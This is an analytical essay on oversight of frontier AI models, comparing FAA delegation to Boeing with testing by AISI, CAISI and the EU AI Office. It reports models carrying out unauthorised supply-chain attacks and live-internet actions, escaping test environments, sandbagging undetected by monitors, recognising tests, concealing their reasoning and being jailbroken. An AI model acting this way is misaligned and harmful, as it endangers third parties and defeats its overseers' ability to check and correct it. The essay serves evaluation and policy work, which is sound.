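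A few experienced engineers with enough time and access to the internal documents could probably have found that MCAS relied on one sensor and that a test pilot had reacted too slowly, so the FAA would not have needed 1,500 more people to understand the system. The international reviewers made a similar recommendation that the FAA take a direct part in the areas most critical to safety and check whether it had enough experienced engineers to do so. They also wanted more specialists in how people interact with machines, of whom the FAA had very few.

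### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020 to give Boeing's representatives direct contact with the FAA, protect them from interference by their managers, and bring in experts to review how companies used their delegated powers. Under these rules, a representative who knew about the ten-second test could have reached an FAA engineer more easily. The representative would still have had to decide that the test was worth mentioning, and the engineer would have needed the time and knowledge to follow it up.

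In a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), its chair, Peter DeFazio, urged the FAA to implement the law without delay. The DOT Office of Inspector General had just made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The Inspector General's office was not convinced that the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious problem at Boeing's unit.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back one of Boeing's delegated powers, the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to operate. FAA staff began issuing all of these certificates for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, after production defects. In August 2023, officials tried to return the power to Boeing. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so, that inspections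 of the 737 were turning up more problems, and that the case for the 787 was based on only three inspections.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had assembled the aircraft incorrectly, so better scrutiny of the design would not have prevented the failure. FAA inspectors, who did not work for Boeing, had been signing the final certificate for every new MAX since 2019, and one of them had presumably passed this aircraft. But they had little chance of finding a mistake that later stages of assembly had covered up.

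The accident stopped the plan to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years, and from September Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) said that eight months of data showed comparable production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. From 20 July, Boeing could again issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft.

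Alternating weeks gave the FAA better evidence than three inspections had. If Boeing's inspectors had routinely overlooked faults that the FAA's would have caught, the results for the two sets of weeks should have differed. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own, so they may have been more careful than usual. The comparison also could not reveal a fault that both groups missed, such as a badly fitted door plug behind a finished cabin wall. The announcement gave no figures for what either group had found.

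FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the change would let his inspectors spend more of their time looking for risks earlier in manufacturing. They would then have a better chance of seeing a door plug before the cabin wall covers it.

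## Government testing of AI models in Britain and the United States

The British and American government bodies that test AI models run the tests with their own staff, often before the public can use a model, but they have no power to stop a company from releasing it. The FAA had almost the reverse problem, because it could keep an aircraft on the ground but relied on Boeing's employees to examine much of the design.

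### What the companies hand over

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both started in 2023 as AI safety institutes and were renamed in 2025. Both depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since 2024 and renegotiated their terms, so every major American frontier developer was now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It can also test in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part.

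Developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block such requests. If a model with safeguards does not help with a cyberattack, a tester cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or its safeguards are preventing it from helping. Removing the safeguards lets the tester find out. But the public will use the version with safeguards, so somebody also has to test the safeguards themselves.

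By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. It has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and voluntary work on security with Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026 it described how its staff had tried to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, so its access extends beyond finished models.

Testers often have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, published a disclosure about its work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Government institutes may get better terms than private evaluators,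 but the company still sets the release date.

Neither institute can demand a model, a longer test or a delay. As of May 2026, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and draft bills to change that had not passed. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger protections against AI threats. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, as saying the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". On 1 December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* still described the prime minister as asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation.

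### Losing access for a month

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, which showed how easily the institute could lose access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

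Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, quoted a senior official as saying this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says the reversal was first reported on 11 October. The next day Narayan said that AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

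The American government did not need a law to interrupt AISI's work, because the companies had no duty to let the institute test anything. Earlier in 2026 it went further and blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. So parts of the American government can restrict a release, even though CAISI cannot.

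De Zoete said AISI had access because of its "trusted relationships" with developers. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill has some reason to avoid embarrassing them. But on 28 September, days after news of the American request, AISI published very unflattering results about OpenAI's flagship model.

### Staff and expertise

AISI reported in May 2024 that it had more than 30 technical researchers. Business Standard called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. It has the skills to build difficult tests. One of them, a simulated company network, took five months to build with help from a security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

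CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, left in April 2026, four days after he started. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

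Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. A government may have to ask for similar sacrifices from other specialists at frontier developers, whatever salary it pays. It also faces the FAA's recruitment problem, because the people who best understand a company's technology have often worked there, and that can become a reason to distrust them.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix that AISI could not check

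In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI had tested for hacking ability. It passed 71.4 per cent of the institute's expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general release, had passed 68.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

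OpenAI released a version to the public anyway and relied on safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests from ordinary users. Its safety claim was therefore mainly about the safeguards. AISI's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards.

OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. According to the company, its external red-teaming campaigns, in which people try to break through a system's protections, confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But AISI could not properly test that version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, also objected that companies have no obligation to listen to evaluators. He accepted that the new safeguards might well be sound,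 and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts.

OpenAI's answer covers the jailbreaks that people had already found and verified. A regulator would also want to know whether a new team could quickly find another. IAEA inspectors in Iraq had a similar difficulty, because they could check everything on a list without learning what was missing from it.

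AISI's earlier results suggest that the final version of GPT-5.5 probably had another universal jailbreak. In December 2025 the British government said that every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. GPT-5.5's new safeguards may have increased that time again. AISI could have found out by testing the final version for perhaps a few days, which seems a small delay for a model this capable. Similarly, resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a problem, accepted the company's plan to deal with it, and did not check that the company had finished the work.

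### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. AISI received a version before the model's release on 3 September and tested it with the cyber classifiers off. AISI gave the model security work in a simulated environment to see whether it would attack anything outside its instructions.

Astra completed a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably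 automated. Astra still occasionally attacked after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clearer what was off limits.

OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, found that Astra misbehaved less than Sol. In its launch announcement, the company said that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never had. The security company Socket noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the announcement left out independent findings of simulated supply chain attacks, although OpenAI did describe them in the model's longer safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also reported there that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

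OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because they tested the model in different situations. Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary coding work and worse in the kind of security work that AISI simulated. A regulator with only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra was safer in both. AISI's results show what independent testing can add, and AISI could obtain them only because OpenAI gave it the model with the classifiers off.

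AISI also had some idea where to look, partly from an embarrassing incident of its own. In one of its cyber evaluations, it had given AI agents internet access to download tools and work more like human attackers. From 25 to 28 July, the agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts, in some cases against real people. Willison quotes these figures from the institute's technical report, which said that the attempts had failed and, as far as AISI knew, had caused no harm. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

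The institute said that information from earlier incidents is valuable for testing new models but does not help find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown. It called how to find them an urgent and open technical question.

None of this stopped OpenAI from releasing the model, which is defensible because it was sold with safeguards designed to block such attacks. But AISI published its results 25 days after the launch, and it could not have required a delay if the safeguards had looked weak.

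### Tests that find less than there is

To find a dangerous ability, testers have to get the model to use it, which they call elicitation. If the model fails, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have given it too few tries or too little time. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. If its real success rate was 20 per cent, a tester who made only three attempts would have had a 51 per cent chance of seeing none succeed.

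A test's time limit affects its result just as much. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network it had spent five months building. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier, succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. The model would have scored zero if AISI had limited each run to five hours.

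AISI described the results as a minimum and said that the models could probably do more. It also cautioned that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In July, AISI had reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score, so evaluators still have to read through what the model did before trusting the result.

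A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without the company's monitors detecting it. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them, so the finding is weak evidence about whether Astra would sandbag unprompted.

Tests for bad behaviour can also miss rare events. AISI's percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with 48 runs of each model, in which Astra completed 14 attacks and Sol completed 3. A model that attacks once in every 1,000 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of completing 48 runs without an attack. If customers then ran it a million times in similar conditions, it would attack about 1,000 times.

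### Recognising the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test from clues such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls worked during the test, but on the road the software cut them back, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The official laboratories measured emissions correctly, and the cars passed for years. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University tested some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment and found emissions well above the limit. After the researchers reported their results in 2014, Volkswagen gave American regulators other explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in 2015, when the regulators were threatening not to approve its next year's models.

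Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent inside a sealed test environment on its own research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

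Evaluators don't have a good way to measure how often a model notices that it is being tested. OpenAI counts the cases in which a model's chain of thought mentions how it will be graded or monitored, which misses cases where the model notices but doesn't write it down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the count falls from one model to the next, the new model may be noticing fewer tests or just mentioning fewer of them.

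AISI considered this the main limitation of its Astra results, and it could have distorted them in either direction. A model that notices a simulation might behave well because it expects someone to read the transcript, or it might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In the July incident the targets were real, and AISI could not tell how far the model had realised this.

The researchers in West Virginia solved their problem by measuring cars in normal use. The nearest equivalent for AI would be records of what models do while working for customers or inside the company that developed them. OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools in both settings, so some of this evidence exists, but outside testers see only what OpenAI shares.

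### Can testing verify what the law asks for?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this kind of testing cannot verify some safety claims. They accept that evaluations and red-teaming can show that a model has a capability, or that its bias stays within certain bounds. But laws and government frameworks increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and would not escape human control. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one, so a clean record would be neutral in Milgrom's terms and should not change a regulator's estimate of whether the model has a hidden objective.

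They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access a law presumes and the access independent testers can get. They found this gap in all seven of the laws and frameworks they examined most closely, including the EU's AI Act. They also compiled a longer list of 21, but they checked only four of those against the original text and had to judge for themselves what testers can realistically obtain. The survey is therefore less convincing than the argument about hidden objectives.

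Seth and Sankarapu also call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. OpenAI's statement about the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 was fragile for the first reason, because AISI could not repeat the check on the version that went on sale.

AISI's results fit the argument fairly well. Its most useful findings all showed that something was present, such as a jailbreak, a willingness to attack or the skill to break into a hardened network. One such finding is enough to refute a claim that a model always stays within its instructions. AISI has not shown that any model lacks hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release by watching behaviour alone. The Astra result hardly counts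 as an example, because the model asked for permission to attack and so was not hiding much.

But their argument depends on a model that hides perfectly. Suppose that a model would misbehave in 30 per cent of the runs it believes are real, which is close to the rate AISI measured for Astra, and that it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, its chance of getting through 48 runs with a clean record is

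(1 − 0.3(1 − *a*))^48

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of a clean record over 48 runs |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 99% | 87% |
| 100% | 100% |

Testers would almost certainly catch a model that recognises half of its tests. At 90 per cent recognition, they would still catch it about three times in four. The calculation treats the runs as independent, which overstates the testers' chances, because a model that recognises a scenario once will probably recognise it again. Seth and Sankarapu are right about a model near the bottom of the table and too pessimistic about one near the top. Nobody can say with confidence where current models fall, because the only common measure of recognition is what the models write down.

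Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there was now "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. He evidently thinks researchers can support a claim that this behavior is absent, at least for now.

Defenders of behavioural testing also point to aviation and medical devices, where regulators rely on it. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics and chemistry limit how those products can fail, and that regulators know the likely failures better. That seems right about airframes and drugs, but MCAS was software, and the FAA never heard about a simulator test that had revealed the danger.

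Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to look inside models. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test used to detect properties such as deception from a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Testers at AISI and CAISI could use such probes if developers gave them access to a model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu say the law does not currently give independent testers that access.

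A probe that accurate would still raise many false alarms if deception were rare. If one response in 1,000 was deceptive, then 100,000 responses would include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would catch at least 95 of them. It would also flag 999 honest responses. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct, and someone would have to work out which ones they were.

Seth and Sankarapu propose combining probes with two other techniques to make up for the weaknesses of any single method. Testers would alter parts of the model's internal activity to see which ones cause a behaviour, and compare the model before and after its safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the developer's analysis inside a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, even if the attempt failed. They think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable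 numbers inside a model. For frontier models with more than 400 billion, the full version is still an aspiration.

If such a trial did not work, they would want governments to ask developers to prove narrower claims. A government could, for example, ask whether AISI's testers had spent 40 hours on the final version of a model's safeguards without getting past them, instead of asking for proof that the model has no hidden objectives.

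## The EU AI Office and American state laws

The European Commission can require AI developers to provide access that the British and American institutes can only request. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. California and New York have no comparable power to test models, but their laws require developers to report regularly on the risks of models they use internally, which the EU's rules require only in part.

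### How the Commission can check a claim

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. Its powers come from the AI Act, which the EU agreed in 2024. If a developer tells the Office that its new model would not help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, the Office can test that claim in stages.

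Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk. Their developers must also test them, including by deliberately attacking them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have a transition period.

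OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to meet these duties. Each signatory writes a general safety framework and a more detailed report on each model it puts on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the Code lets each signatory define its own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. Two developers could therefore get the same result on the same hacking test and draw opposite conclusions.

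If the documents do not settle the matter, the Commission can request information under Article 91 of the Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and by when, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office could ask for a list of every hacking test the developer has run on the model, including abandoned ones. Unlike Dye's silent manager, a developer that received this request would have to disclose the test, refuse to answer or lie.

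The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion (an invented figure), that is €1.2 billion. If the developer thought the Commission had a 5 per cent chance of discovering a false answer, the expected fine would be at most €60 million, which might be less than the cost of delaying a major model. A 50 per cent chance would raise the expected fine to as much as €600 million. The size of the fine therefore matters less if the Commission has no other way to check the developer's answers.

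When the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the source code or to an API, the interface that lets software send tasks to a model. The Office would then have evidence that the developer had not selected. Its evaluators would still face the problems AISI has with time limits and with models that can detect a test. If they found a serious risk, the Commission could require the developer to reduce it or withdraw the model.

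These stages are slow compared with the release of new models. The first requests went out in late August, and the Commission was still assessing replies in early December. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The Commission does not always have to wait, because Article 92 also lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 experts.

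### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August.)

The title, "Simple request for information", leaves some doubt about whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes requests to developers of general-purpose models as legally binding. But it says companies may ignore a "simple" request about finished AI systems, although they can still be fined for a misleading reply. The companies did answer, so the Commission has not had to settle the question.

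Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety and about 20 companies got questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission also enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work, because Virkkunen thought evaluating these models now takes a lot of expertise and enough time. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, so the guidance could make a real difference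 if the Commission holds companies to it.

The Office was also looking into two sets of incidents from the summer. During tests, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three other organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin cites a Euronews report that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

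On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more detailed questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

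In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture, partly because companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. A regulator cannot get information from a company that does not have it. At Davis-Besse, no document request would have revealed the hole, because nobody had found it yet. If an AI developer has no record of what its agents did, a regulator needs the power to require it to keep one.

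### Staff and access

The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. They cannot all be testing models, because the Office also deals with copyright and supervises some AI systems built on general-purpose models. For comparison, AISI, which had no laws to enforce, had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has far too few people. The Commission replies that the rules are fit for purpose and have already made companies give regulators information, though its spokesman declined to say what.

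The Office can draw on outside expertise. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, sits on the Scientific Panel, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The panel can advise on which questions to ask, but its members have other jobs, and it did not meet in person until 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office can also appoint experts under Article 92, who could help more because they could carry out the tests. But it would have to find people with no stake in the result, and some of the best-qualified evaluators already work for the developers under contract.

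The Commission can also have trouble getting access to a model. By May 2026, before its powers applied, it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without discussing access to the company's models, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access. The EU later tested Anthropic's Mythos, but only after a months-long delay that followed American export control orders. An EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. The Commission now has a legal right to access, but a company would be in a difficult position if the American government forbade access that the Commission had ordered.

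The AI Office may also be reluctant to use its strongest powers. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to add to the tension.

In a letter that Uuk summarises, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance by checking how much computing power a developer uses and how its models scored in evaluations.

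### The circularity problem

A regulator usually first establishes that the law covers an activity. It can then demand information, judge whether the company has complied, and punish it if not. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment disrupts this sequence. Whether the law covers an internal model may depend on the computing power used to train it, its capabilities, and what the company uses it for. But the regulator may have no right to demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the model.

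Their clearest example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers could not deploy a model without complying, but the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that used a powerful model only for its own research could ignore the department for years, because the department would not know whom to ask and the ban would not apply until the company released the model.

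A regulator would soon hear about a dangerous product because customers, researchers, journalists and rival companies can use it. None of them can use an internal model, so the regulator would not get the same warning about one. The IAEA had a similar difficulty with undeclared sites in Iraq before 1991.

The argument is strongest when nobody knows that the developer exists. That is unlikely at the frontier, where training a model takes so much money and equipment that regulators can identify most of the companies from news coverage. The Commission found about ten companies to question about safety. Regulators are much less likely to know about a particular model inside one of those companies.

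Article 52 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this. It requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes the training compute threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Under Article 91, the Commission can also question a developer it already supervises, and could ask for a list of the models the company uses internally. The developer might reply that the law doesn't cover some of those models.

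Such a reply may be right. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Kwon and Casper think this exemption is narrower than it looks. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and under one of its recitals, a model counts as on the market once the developer has built it into such a system. An internal model usually needs connections to tools and company software to do useful work, so most internal models would come under the Act this way. On their reading, a company could not avoid the Act by calling the work research, because the exemption for scientific research does not extend to speeding up commercial development. They acknowledge that the boundaries remain untested.

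A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a more limited view. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. On that view, the Commission could question a company about a test only after the test had gone wrong and somebody had noticed. It could not check beforehand whether the company's containment was adequate. Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader theory, that an escape could show that the company had failed to assess risks during its internal research.

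### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026 and found them nearly identical on internal use.

Both laws require large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess the risk of a catastrophe from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must review their assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. Every quarter, they must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents, and California's law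 protects some employees who raise concerns.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the regulator learns which developers or models the law covers | Developers notify it of models above a computing threshold | It has to find out for itself | Developers register, and renew every two years |
| What it routinely gets about a model used only internally | The developer's general safety framework | A confidential risk summary each quarter | A confidential risk summary each quarter |
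| How it can check what the developer says | It can request documents and evaluate models, though the Act's reach over internal models is in dispute | No independent verification mechanism | No independent verification mechanism |

The quarterly summaries partly solve the problem that a state must know a model exists before it can ask about it, because developers have to report without being asked. The summaries also make a developer's silence more informative, for the reason Dye gave. If every large developer must file each quarter, the state will know that one that files nothing has broken the law.

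New York's register deals with the easier part of the problem, which is identifying the companies developing frontier models in the state. Officials will not learn from it which models those companies use internally or what the models can do.

The summaries also depend heavily on the developer's own judgement. Neither law defines "extensively", so each company decides when its staff have gone from trying out a model to relying on it. The company also sets its own criteria for which changes to a model require new disclosures. If it counts only changes that speed up the model's research work by at least 5 per cent, it can make 30 successive changes of 2 per cent each, which together make the model 81 per cent faster (1.02^30 ≈ 1.81), without having to disclose any of them.

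The EU has a version of this problem too. Under the Code of Practice, developers update their model reports when a model's capabilities change materially, such as when it gets new tools, but the developer decides which changes are material.

Even a careful summary does not contain the test results. An official might read that a company tested its internal coding agent and found a low risk of sabotage. The official cannot see how many tests the company ran or what would have counted as failure, and has no right to send in an auditor. Developers review their own frameworks once a year. By the first section's arithmetic, the summary is probably close to a report in which the developer picks the results.

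EU officials can in principle assess safety claims much more thoroughly, because they can ask for the underlying evidence. But developers submit detailed model reports only for models they put on the market. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that these reports must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. So the Office may eventually learn how a marketed model was used internally, but by then the developer may have spent months using it to help build its successor.

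### What developers could disclose

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies in any detail what developers should disclose about internal deployment. Charnock and colleagues propose questions about what internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has and who is in charge.

Kwon and Casper, among others, define an internal model as one that is available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues begin by changing this definition to include any model that does sensitive work there, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the public can also use it. This seems right, because an agent that can edit a company's training code is no less risky when customers can also pay to chat with the same model.

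Some of their questions are about quantities, such as whether a model typically works without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, what share of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to these models. Company logs should contain this information, so a regulator with access to the logs could check the company's answers. These questions are also better than asking whether human oversight is adequate, because a company that reviews 5 per cent of changes can't truthfully give the same answer as one that reviews 95 per cent.

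Other questions are descriptive, such as what safeguards are in place, and a safe company and an unsafe one might give much the same answers. Charnock and colleagues therefore also want developers to say how they have tried to defeat their own safeguards. David Rein of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic did not know about them, even an honest disclosure beforehand would have left them out.

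Developers would also report scores on a few public tests of research and programming ability every 90 days or after each major update to an internal model, whichever came sooner. This would reveal some changes between quarterly summaries, although the developer would presumably decide which updates were major. The best models may also score close to the maximum on these tests, in which case a large improvement would hardly raise their scores.

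Kwon and Casper consider changing what triggers a developer's duties. A law could apply to any model that does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This matches the risk well, but only the company knows whether its model qualifies, which brings back the circularity. Alternatively, a law could apply once a company has used a certain amount of computing power to run a model. Computing power is easier to measure and harder to disguise, and where a developer rents its computers, the owner should have records too. But harmless work can also use a great deal of computing power.

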